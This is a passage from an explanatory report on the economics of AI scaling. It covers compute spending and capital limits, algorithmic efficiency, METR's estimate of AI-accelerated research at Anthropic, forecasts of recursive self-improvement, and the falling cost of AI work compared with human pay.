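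The Information takes the opposite view, that capital rather than compute has become the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, and a McKinsey projection that implies nearly $7 trillion of investment by 2030. Epoch AI's figure is lower, at $38 billion a gigawatt. Both views may be right, but for different borrowers. Google and Broadcom back Anthropic, whereas a small company that rents out chips may have no such backer.

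Analysts expect the growth in spending to end soon. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows the largest cloud companies spending $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. The consensus forecast is about $1.1 trillion in 2027, followed by three years at nearly the same level. If the forecast is right, the computing power added each year will eventually grow only about 1.49-fold a year. If training runs kept growing fivefold a year, a single run's share of that new computing power would then rise from 1% to 100% in under four years. But analysts have a poor record of forecasting this spending, and their forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

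### The share sell-off of autumn 2026

Shares in companies tied to AI fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. Investors might sell such shares because they worry about how companies will finance their spending, doubt that the spending will earn enough, or expect politicians to slow data centre construction.

Only the first two reasons are relevant to a cost limit. If voters or legislators block data centres, the slowdown is a political choice. Even the doubts about earnings are not evidence about what models can do, because share prices depend on how much profit investors expect and how much they had already paid for it. A company's shares can fall while its sales rise if investors expected sales to rise faster.

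The sell-off could still slow training runs by making it more expensive to raise money. A company whose shares have lost a quarter of their value must sell a third more of them to raise the same sum. That matters to the cloud companies, whose cash no longer covers their spending, and to Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. Any effect on compute would be delayed, because most data centres already under construction will open anyway. If lenders and shareholders do provide less money, the effect should appear in new orders during 2027 and in the size of training runs a year or two later.

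### Can revenue keep up?

Bengio and colleagues warned in February 2026 that investment might not last, because consumers' trust in AI was low, many firms were struggling to use it, and the returns on hundreds of billions of dollars of spending were uncertain. If that spending failed to produce revenue, companies might cut it sharply, and the fivefold growth in training compute would slow substantially. As a small example of how this can happen, the report cites GPT-4.5, which OpenAI withdrew even though it improved on earlier models by about as much as scaling laws predicted.

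Optimists reply that better models earn more revenue, which pays for more compute, which produces better models. Events since February support this argument, as the two leading laboratories' revenue more than tripled within eight months. You and Bye are cautious about reading too much into this. Revenue may have jumped because coding agents became good enough to use in late 2025, just as it jumped after ChatGPT appeared, before growth slowed. Whether it jumps again depends on how many such thresholds lie ahead. Growth at this pace also has to end eventually, because AI revenue that tripled every year would equal the present world economy in about six years.

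A rough calculation suggests that revenue could pay for the present trend until about 2030, but not for long afterwards. It assumes that the two laboratories' combined revenue grows by 50% a year from August 2026, far more slowly than it has been growing. By early 2030 revenue would be about $430 billion, and a $75 billion training run would take about 17% of it. A year later a run would cost $263 billion, or 40% of revenue, and a year after that $919 billion, or 94%. The laboratories would also have to pay for experiments, staff and serving customers. Faster revenue growth would allow the trend to last longer, but revenue would have to grow about 3.5-fold a year to sustain it indefinitely.

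The warning is therefore premature for the late 2020s but sound for the longer run. Training compute can't keep growing fivefold a year through the 2030s unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster. A sudden loss of investor confidence could end the trend earlier, and Epoch AI, in its projections to 2030, lists investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

### What slower growth would do to capability

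A slower rise in compute would not stop progress, but it could delay it by years. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate the delay with a simple model. In it, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Researchers improve the methods by running experiments, and experiments need compute as well. When compute grows more slowly, both sources of progress therefore slow down together. In the long run

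growth rate of time horizon = *c* × growth rate of compute

where *c* is a constant that Whitfill and colleagues estimate from OpenAI's history. If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon halves too, and each doubling takes twice as long.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's forecasts of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under the old trend, agents would complete month-long tasks half the time by 2029. The slowdown would delay this to 2033, and would delay completing them 80% of the time by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins.

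The table applies the same rule to two slower rates of growth. It shows how long agents would need to get from tasks that take a person a working week to tasks that take a working year, about 5.6 doublings. One column starts from the seven-month doubling time METR measured up to 2025, and the other from the 3.6 months in more recent reports.

| Growth of compute | Time needed, if horizons now double every 7 months | Time needed, if horizons now double every 3.6 months |
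|---|---|---|
| 5-fold a year (the present trend) | 3.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 2.5-fold a year (in step with chip production) | 5.8 years | 3.0 years |
| 1.49-fold a year (flat spending) | 13.3 years | 6.8 years |

Even in the model's slowest case, agents can do year-long tasks by about 2040. If the model is right, the end of rapid compute growth would delay AI's ability to do most long computer tasks, but would not by itself prevent it permanently.

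The evidence for the model is limited. Compute and time horizons both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, and any two quantities that grow steadily will look proportional, whether or not one causes the other. So Whitfill and colleagues also compared language models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and the Chinese Qwen 2.5, each of which uses the same training methods for all its models. Time horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, and a single slope accounted for about 91% of the variation. The gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models, though less after correcting for how efficiently each used its compute. If the levelling off is real, delays would be longer than the model predicts.

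Recent history suggests an error in the other direction. The time horizon's doubling time has fallen from seven months to 3.6 without a matching jump in compute growth, so something else must have sped up progress. The main version of the model leaves little room for this because it assumes that only compute improves methods. In an extended version that includes researchers' work, a slowdown in compute slows progress less if the research workforce keeps growing quickly. The main version also assumes that AI systems cannot do enough research themselves to keep progress going without more chips.

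## Can better methods make up for slower growth in compute?

Laboratories that can't get enough new chips can try to get more out of the ones they have. Cleaner training text, a better model design or a better way of adjusting the model's weights can each give the same capability with less compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, and they measure it by comparing how much compute models from different years needed to reach the same score. If one model needed 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another needed 3 × 10^24 a year later, methods became three times as efficient in that year.

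Epoch AI estimates a gain of about threefold a year for language models. Image recognition improved more slowly between 2012 and 2019. According to an estimate Lu cites, the compute needed to match AlexNet, a well-known model from 2012, halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year.

Researchers call training compute multiplied by the efficiency of methods "effective compute". If compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. If compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, in step with chip production, methods would have to improve sixfold a year to keep that pace. With flat spending, compute would grow about 1.49-fold a year and methods would have to improve tenfold. Because gains compound, methods would take about 2.1 years to improve tenfold at their current rate (ln 10 ÷ ln 3 = 2.1), so they would have to improve about twice as fast as now.

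The threefold figure covers only the final training run and leaves out the large cost of finding the better method. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with only 9.6% going to the final runs of released models. The shares at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. These costs are consistent with Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that slower growth in compute also slows the search for better methods.

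### Ideas that work only at large scale

Researchers also dispute how much of the measured progress comes from ideas that would help at any scale. One widely cited estimate is that methods improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of that gain by removing important innovations from small models. Those innovations accounted for less than a tenfold improvement, and the researchers estimated that innovations they hadn't tested added less than another tenfold. Most of the remainder came from changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. The largest was the switch from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to transformers, which are used in nearly all of today's language models.

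Suppose a new method halves the compute needed for a run of 10^20 FLOP, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in scale. At 10^26 FLOP, it would cut the compute needed by a factor of 128. Anyone measuring progress at the leading laboratories would record that 128-fold improvement, while a university with only enough chips for the smaller run would gain a factor of two. Most of the method's benefit would therefore depend on continued growth in compute.

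If most progress is of this kind, methods are a poor substitute for compute, because part of the threefold annual gain would disappear once training runs stopped growing. Progress may also be less steady than the average suggests. If one design change accounts for most of a decade's improvement, progress in the next decade may depend on whether anybody finds another as good.

### The case for repeated doublings

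Lu's argument, from March 2026, is that scaling can continue only if efficiency keeps doubling. Lu separates the compute that appears in a scaling law from the resources it takes to supply it, such as chips, electricity and time. Efficiency is the ratio between them, and it depends on the chips, the precision of the arithmetic, the design of the model and the software that keeps the chips busy. If a developer has the same resources every year and efficiency doubles *d* times a year, then after *t* years the reducible error, as a fraction of what it was at the start, is

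(1 + (2^(*dt*) − 1) / (*d* × ln 2))^(−*κ*)

where *κ* is the exponent that relates error to compute. With the 2022 law's exponent of about 0.15, ten years without any gain in efficiency would cut the reducible error by 30%. If efficiency doubled every 16 months, the cut would be 58%. If methods improved threefold and chips 1.49-fold every year, it would be 89%. Lu uses a smaller exponent, 0.063, which makes progress slower in all three cases.

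The conclusion follows almost by arithmetic, since a developer who needs ever more compute on a fixed budget must get more compute for the money. But this is a requirement for continued progress, not a reason to expect it. Lu compares the doublings to Moore's law, the long run of regular improvements in computer chips, and describes that law as an expectation the industry organised its investment around, not a law of nature. Whether methods can keep improving this fast depends on who does the research, and by 2026 AI was doing a growing share of it.

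### AI as a researcher

A laboratory improves its methods by having ideas and testing them. If AI can do both, the amount of research a laboratory can do no longer depends on how many people it can hire. Better methods also produce better AI systems, which can find still better methods. In principle, this loop could replace growth in compute altogether.

There are two main reasons to doubt it. The first is that testing ideas takes compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally:

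speed of research = √(labour × compute for experiments)

In this model, a laboratory with 100 times the labour and no extra chips does research only ten times as fast. Ideas also get harder to find because researchers try the easy improvements first, so a laboratory needs more and more research effort to maintain a steady pace.

Evidence on how much AI helps individual workers is mixed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that such a rise implies a researcher's total output has more than doubled, if the code is as good and as concise as before, though others at METR disagree. Respondents to a survey that METR (2026) published in May said AI had multiplied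 the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2.

People can badly misjudge how much AI tools speed up their work, though. METR's controlled trial in early 2025 found that AI tools made experienced programmers about 20% slower. When METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, many developers refused to take part because they might have to work without AI. Those developers were probably the ones who would have gained the most from AI, so METR considers the new results unreliable.

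### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence about a whole laboratory comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

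The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

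METR judged overall that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, but that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's part in it and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact model-training tasks on their own.

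Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions cover the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers have to take METR's word that nothing obvious would block further acceleration. Mowshowitz adds that the public models alone would fit a simpler explanation, in which the Claude Mythos model was a single jump and progress otherwise continued at its old pace. The models that Anthropic had used only internally rule out that explanation.

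The 80% figure deserves the most caution because progress can speed up for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. METR itself thinks other causes probably contributed to Anthropic's gains in late 2025.

If the doubling is real and AI caused most of it, AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by far more than two times. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, works backwards from the doubling to estimate the speedup. Methods are only one of the two factors in effective compute, so they must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to grow twice as fast. Cotra widens this to between 2 and 3 times to allow for uncertainty about AI's share. The pace of improvement grows only with the square root of research labour,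 so labour must have risen 4 to 9 times. Several months of faster research have also used up easy ideas, which brings the estimate to about ten times.

In informal Slack polls, some Anthropic staff estimated a twelvefold speed-up, which fits this figure. METR gave these estimates little weight because the respondents had hardly thought about them. The estimates are also far above the 1.4 to 2 times in METR's own survey, although that survey was several months older and measured the value of work rather than its speed. If the true speed-up is closer to the survey's range, either AI caused less of the acceleration than METR guessed or research depends more on labour than Cotra's square root implies.

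### Choosing the right experiment

When compute is scarce, a researcher who picks better experiments is as valuable as extra chips. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this skill separately from programming in *TasteVal*. They wrote eight new research tasks, such as choosing the training text for a small language model. In each attempt, a person or a model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The same coding agent wrote the programs for every attempt and ran them on a single H100 chip, with a limit of 40 hours of computing time.

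Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing the experiments, and the best attempt set the human standard. If a model needed 20 hours to match a score that took the expert 40, its multiplier was 2. Twenty models made six attempts at each task. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

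The final scores improved much more slowly. Models' performance relative to the experts after the full 40 hours doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. But AI had become much faster at reaching a good result, which is still very useful to a laboratory that is short of chips.

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' submissions for originality. Most tuned a known recipe or combined published parts, a few changed a published part, and none contained an invention. Jaffe and Sherburn take this as a warning that progress could slow when easy improvements run out. But none of the human submissions contained an invention either, so the tasks may not have required one.

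Real research is messier than these tasks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. The tasks also didn't require anyone to decide which problem was worth solving, and other tests suggest that models are weaker at that. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models chose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI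 proposals with what researchers went on to publish. The proposals matched the broad directions of the field but did far worse on concrete approaches.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

AI can speed up research without setting off a runaway process. In a simple version of the loop, each unit of progress makes AI a better researcher and so leads to *r* further units. Those lead to *r*² more, and so on, so the total is

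1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1 / (1 − *r*)

If *r* is one half, progress settles at twice its old speed. The sum grows without limit only if *r* reaches 1, and AI could then sustain its own progress.

In a September essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that research gets harder as it advances, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that laboratories may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He still expects very fast progress compared with almost any other technology, and accepts that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

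Naam estimates that *r* is between 0.1 and 0.2 in the simple loop, which would make progress 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast as without AI's help. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculates that METR's figures, published six weeks after Naam's, imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. That would put *r* at about 0.4, more than twice Naam's estimate but less than half of what a self-sustaining loop would need. At the low end of METR's range, where progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before, Naam's estimate could still be right.

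*The economics of recursive self-improvement* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) puts the loop closer to the threshold. For progress in methods to sustain itself, each extra point on the Epoch index must raise research effort by about 17%. Based on reported gains, the paper estimates the actual increase at about 9%. Jaffe and Sherburn add the benefit of choosing experiments better, which the paper left out, and find that the loop could sustain itself under most of the paper's assumptions about research. But this holds only if AI runs the whole laboratory. If people still receive a third of the research budget, the loop sustains itself only under the more favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

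### Forecasts for 2027 and 2040

The AI Futures Project expects AI to run the whole laboratory soon. In August 2026 its most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. The group's rough threshold for this is the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than only the world's best human ones. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved the forecast to 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, assuming that nobody deliberately slows progress. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

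METR's report was their biggest reason. Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November 2026, and none of the others had given it a higher chance. They tried several methods, and most pointed to 2027. Extending the recent trend in research judgement gave July or September 2027, while extending staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods use METR's figures or what Anthropic reports about itself.

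In a debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. That is later than 2027 partly because automating all work is a much larger task than automating AI research. Erdil still gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. That is well below the AI Futures Project's odds for white-collar work a year earlier.

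The forecasts differ on how *r* changes as AI takes over more of the research. Lifland and colleagues think it is rising, because each recent point on the Epoch index seems to have sped up research by more than the one before. On that view, AI's labour and judgement can largely replace additional experiments, and the loop passes the threshold once people are no longer the slowest part. Naam expects the rising difficulty of research to offset most of what AI adds. A date like Erdil's also makes sense if experiments, or tasks that AI still can't do, limit progress however much labour is available.

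METR's findings can't settle this, because they come from a period in which Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year, so its AI researchers had plenty of new chips to test their ideas on. If the speed-up would continue without new chips, better methods could more than make up for flat spending on compute. Doubling the old rate of progress implies that methods improve about 45-fold a year (15² ÷ 5), and tenfold would be enough. If the speed-up depends on new chips, a shortage would slow AI researchers as it slows human ones. No leading laboratory has yet had AI do much of its research while its supply of compute stayed flat.

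## Is AI work becoming cheaper than human work?

Better chips and methods make AI cheaper to train and run, but that doesn't settle whether it is becoming cheaper than human work. The price of a fixed level of ability, such as passing a certain exam, has fallen steeply, while the price of using the best available model has risen. An employer choosing between AI and a person cares most about the price of a completed task, including failed attempts and checking, and nobody has yet measured that price well.

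### The price of a fixed level of ability

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises a study by Epoch AI that used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For each score and date, Epoch AI looked for the cheapest way to reach that score, with any model and any amount of reasoning. The cost of reaching a given score fell by 47% a quarter on average, or 13-fold a year. It fell fastest in mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year) and slowest in the games (7- to 10-fold). The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), dates this trend from 2023, and coarser evidence suggests it goes back to late 2021.

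The most striking example of falling costs comes from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, a new OpenAI reasoning model scored 75% at a cost of about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The cost fell 725-fold on the unrounded figures, or about 80-fold a year, which is far from typical.

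Prices fall fastest when an ability is new. The cost of reaching a given score falls at first by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year, and two years later by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for an ability nobody else offers, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

How fast AI prices fall determines how long a high price keeps people in work. Suppose AI can do a job but costs 100 times what a person charges. AI would match the person's price after 1.8 years if its price fell 13-fold a year, or after three years if it fell 4.7-fold a year.

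*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026; first published in November 2025) found a somewhat slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year. It used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and included only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. The price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on AIME, the school mathematics competition. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, the estimate was 4.7-fold, but it is based on so few models that the data are also consistent with no decline. Prices on GPQA Diamond fell much faster for high scores (31-fold a year) than for low ones (1.7-fold), which fits Epoch's finding that prices fall more slowly once models have had an ability for some time.

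The cost of reaching a given benchmark score may also fall faster than the cost of useful work. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) warns that small models trained to imitate expensive ones seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a far slower decline in the market as a whole. Zhu, an Oxford researcher, matched thousands of list prices to a scale of ability built from 64 benchmarks, then estimated how the price per token changed for models of equal ability. The price fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%, but it did not fall in the last seven months. At 40% a year, the job that starts at 100 times a person's price would take nine years to match that price.

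Part of the difference is that Epoch tracked the cheapest option and Zhu tracked the whole range of models on sale. But even the cheapest listings in Zhu's data fell in price by only 37% or 57% a year, depending on the level of ability. Another reason is that a price per token leaves out how many tokens a model uses. Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens for the same score, at about a third of the total cost. Each token cost nearly three times as much, so an index of token prices would show a large increase even though the buyer spent about two-thirds less.

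Buyers also have to switch models to get most of these savings. In Zhu's data, the list price of a model already on sale fell by only about 7% a year, and nearly all the improvement came from new models that offered more ability at a similar price.

### Are AI companies selling below cost?

Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, objected that AI companies have lost large amounts of investors' money. Prices may have fallen partly because the companies subsidise their users, in which case prices could rise again.

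A constant subsidy can't explain a falling price, though. If customers always pay half the true cost, price and cost fall at the same rate. Only a growing subsidy could make the price fall faster than the cost, and a subsidy can grow only within limits. If companies charged the full cost at first and a tenth of it two years later, the subsidy would account for a tenfold fall in price. At 13-fold a year, the price falls 169-fold in two years, so the true cost would still have fallen about 17-fold, or about fourfold a year.

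Gundlach and colleagues tested for such effects with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell 4.6-fold a year for open-weight models and 5.3-fold for all models. On AIME the gap was wider, at 4.7-fold and 11.7-fold, so subsidies or shrinking profit margins may explain more of the fall there, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. After allowing for cheaper chips, Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold annual fall in prices to better methods.

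Subsidies may be holding down today's prices, but they can't explain most of a decline this large. Going by company accounts, Anthropic could have covered its third-quarter operating loss by charging about 3% more, if its customers had bought as much, though OpenAI's finances looked worse.

### The price of the best available ability

The newest abilities got more expensive even as older ones got cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Both trends can hold at once. If the price of inference falls tenfold but the next small gain in score takes 100 times as much inference, achieving the record score costs ten times as much as before.

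The share of progress that depends on this extra spending varies by test. Gundlach and colleagues associate about half of the improvement on GPQA Diamond with higher spending. On AIME and SWE-bench Verified, the best models' progress was only 12% to 14% faster than cost-adjusted progress.

These figures concern exam questions and short software fixes. For longer jobs, Ord examined what an agent costs per hour of human work in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025). He took the cost of a task at the agent's 50% time horizon and divided it by the time a person would need. If running an agent costs $50 for a task that takes a person two hours, its hourly cost is $25, however quickly the agent finishes.

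Ord worked out each agent's hourly cost from a METR chart showing how far its time horizon rose as it spent more on each task. At their most economical, the agents cost from 40 cents an hour, for xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5, to $40 an hour, for OpenAI's o3. The human software engineers cost at least $120 an hour. But agents cost much more near the limit of their ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. At its full time horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour and failed half the time.

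Agents with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord concluded that there was moderate evidence that these costs were rising exponentially, and that the gap would keep growing between the length of task AI can do in principle and the length worth paying it to do. He noted that the chart covered few models and that METR had estimated the prices of o3 and GPT-5 from those of o1, an especially expensive model.

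### Why the same data gave opposite answers

A later reply to Ord also used METR's data but found no rise in cost relative to human pay. It multiplied each attempt's token count by the model's list price, then divided by what METR's human workers would have cost for the same task. For successful attempts at tasks close to an agent's 50% time horizon, recent leading models cost about 3% as much as people. This ratio had not risen as time horizons grew from minutes to hours, and among successful attempts it was no higher for longer tasks than for shorter ones.

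The two analyses disagree because of how Ord's chart relates spending to time horizon. The chart sets a maximum budget for every task and counts an attempt as a failure if it doesn't finish within that budget. As the budget rises, the agent starts to pass some tasks much longer than its fitted time horizon, and those successes raise the horizon. Ord then divided the large budget those tasks needed by the shorter time horizon.

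For example, a successful GPT-5 attempt at a one- to two-hour task typically cost $1.29. But GPT-5's time horizon reached one to two hours only when the maximum budget was above $10, because that horizon depended on successes at much longer tasks. By the reply's calculation, Ord's method overstated typical hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model. Errors that vary this much could easily create or hide a trend across models.

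The reply is biased in the other direction. Among tasks of the same length, agents probably succeed more often on the cheaper ones, so counting only successes makes AI look cheaper than it is. Including failures raised the costs of OpenAI's early reasoning models but barely changed those of most other models, and there was still no upward trend.

A second test in the reply examined more directly whether higher spending was driving progress. It counted an attempt as a success only if the agent finished the task for less than a set fraction of the human cost. With caps from 1/4 down to 1/32 of human cost, the 50% time horizon still doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months. At $120 an hour for human work, the lowest cap is $3.75 for a task that takes a human one hour. If agents had been improving mainly by spending a larger share of human pay, a cap that low should have slowed their progress considerably.

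*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, distinguishes two reasons an agent's bill can grow. The agent may be doing bigger jobs, for which a person would also charge more, or it may be spending a larger fraction of what a person would charge. Only a rise in that fraction brings a cost limit closer. Redwood suspected that most progress in 2025 came from bigger jobs at a similar fraction of the human price, with some exceptions in competition mathematics.

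For typical work near an agent's time horizon, the reply gives the better estimate, because an employer can stop an agent that has spent too much and so avoid paying for the most expensive successes. But Ord's curves show that getting close to the limit of any model's ability is expensive. Redwood Research thinks that near that limit, eight times as much inference might double the time horizon on easily checked work. Each doubling would then make an hour of work four times as expensive. Starting from 3% of human pay, the cost would rise to 12%, then 48%, then 192%, so extra spending could buy about two doublings before AI cost more than people.

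Even if Ord is right about the trend, the price of any particular ability keeps falling after launch. Epoch AI makes this point in answer to Ord, whose comparison included only models that were among the best when they came out. Suppose the launch price of the longest tasks, relative to human pay, rises *g*-fold a year, while the price of any given ability falls *f*-fold a year. The longest task that AI can do for less than a person then advances more slowly than the longest task it can do at any price. Its speed, as a fraction of the headline speed, is

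1 / (1 + ln *g* / ln *f*)

If *g* is 3 and *f* is 5, the fraction is 0.59, so if the time horizon doubles every seven months, the affordable horizon doubles every 12. If *f* is 13, the affordable horizon doubles every 10 months. Even if *g* is 18 and *f* is only 5, the affordable horizon grows about a third as fast as the time horizon. Rising launch prices would delay cheap automation by more each year, but would prevent it only if prices stopped falling after launch.

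### The price of a completed task

An attempt that costs 3% of a person's pay isn't a bargain if 100 attempts are needed for one success. A simple model of this treats failure like radioactive decay. As in Sinha and colleagues' calculation, the risk of a fatal mistake stays the same throughout, so an agent's success rate halves with every *h* hours of task length, where *h* is the 50% time horizon. For a task that takes a person *L* hours,

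chance of success = 2^(−*L*/*h*)

If the agent costs *c* for each hour of task length, one attempt costs *c* × *L*. An employer who keeps trying needs 2^(*L*/*h*) attempts on average, so a completed task costs *c* × *L* × 2^(*L*/*h*). A person paid *w* an hour costs *w* × *L*. The agent is cheaper as long as *c* × 2^(*L*/*h*) is less than *w*, which means

*L* < *h* × log₂(*w*/*c*)

If a person earns $120 an hour and the agent costs $10, the limit is 3.6 times *h*. When *h* is two hours, the limit is 7.2 hours, and the table shows what happens on either side of it.

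| Task length for a person | One attempt | Attempts per success | AI's cost per completed task | Person's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | $20 | 2 | $40 | $240 |
| 4 hours | $40 | 4 | $160 | $480 |
| 8 hours | $80 | 16 | $1,280 | $960 |
| 16 hours | $160 | 256 | $40,960 | $1,920 |

Cheaper compute does little to extend the longest task worth giving to an agent. Cutting the agent's cost tenfold, to $1 an hour, raises this limit only from 3.6 to 6.9 times *h*, while doubling *h* doubles it. If *h* doubles every 3.6 months, both *h* and the limit grow tenfold in a year. A 13-fold fall in price over the same year would only about double the limit.

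The limit also applies if a firm tries the agent just once and gives the job to a person when the agent fails. The attempt costs *c* × *L* and has a 2^(−*L*/*h*) chance of saving *w* × *L*, so it is worth making under the same condition as before. This matters because retrying doesn't help on tasks that an agent always fails.

The half-life model itself needs correcting, however. Ord, who proposed it, accepts in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that an agent's risk of failure probably falls as it gets further into a task. Agents then do better on tasks longer than their 50% horizon than the half-life model predicts, and worse on shorter ones. The correction comes from a reanalysis of METR's data by Gus Hamilton, in which

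chance of success = 2^(−(*L*/*h*)^*κ*)

and the break-even length becomes *h* × (log₂(*w*/*c*))^(1/*κ*). A value of 1 for *κ* gives the half-life model, and lower values mean that the risk falls faster. *The Half-Life Tax*, an interactive model of what agents cost, puts *κ* between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and at 0.37 for people. It adds that *κ* doesn't depend on a model's size. Larger models make fewer mistakes but show no sign of acquiring people's greater staying power on long tasks.

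METR's own S-shaped curve falls even more slowly. The 50% and 80% horizons that Bengio and colleagues give for the best systems imply a slope *b* of about 0.86. The next table compares break-even task lengths for a person paid $120 an hour.

| How success falls with task length | Break-even length, agent at $10 an hour | Break-even length, agent at $1 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life model (*κ* = 1) | 3.6 × *h* | 6.9 × *h* |
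| Falling risk, *κ* = 0.9 | 4.1 × *h* | 8.6 × *h* |
| Falling risk, *κ* = 0.6 | 8.4 × *h* | 25 × *h* |
| METR's curve, *b* = 0.86 | 16 × *h* | about 260 × *h* |

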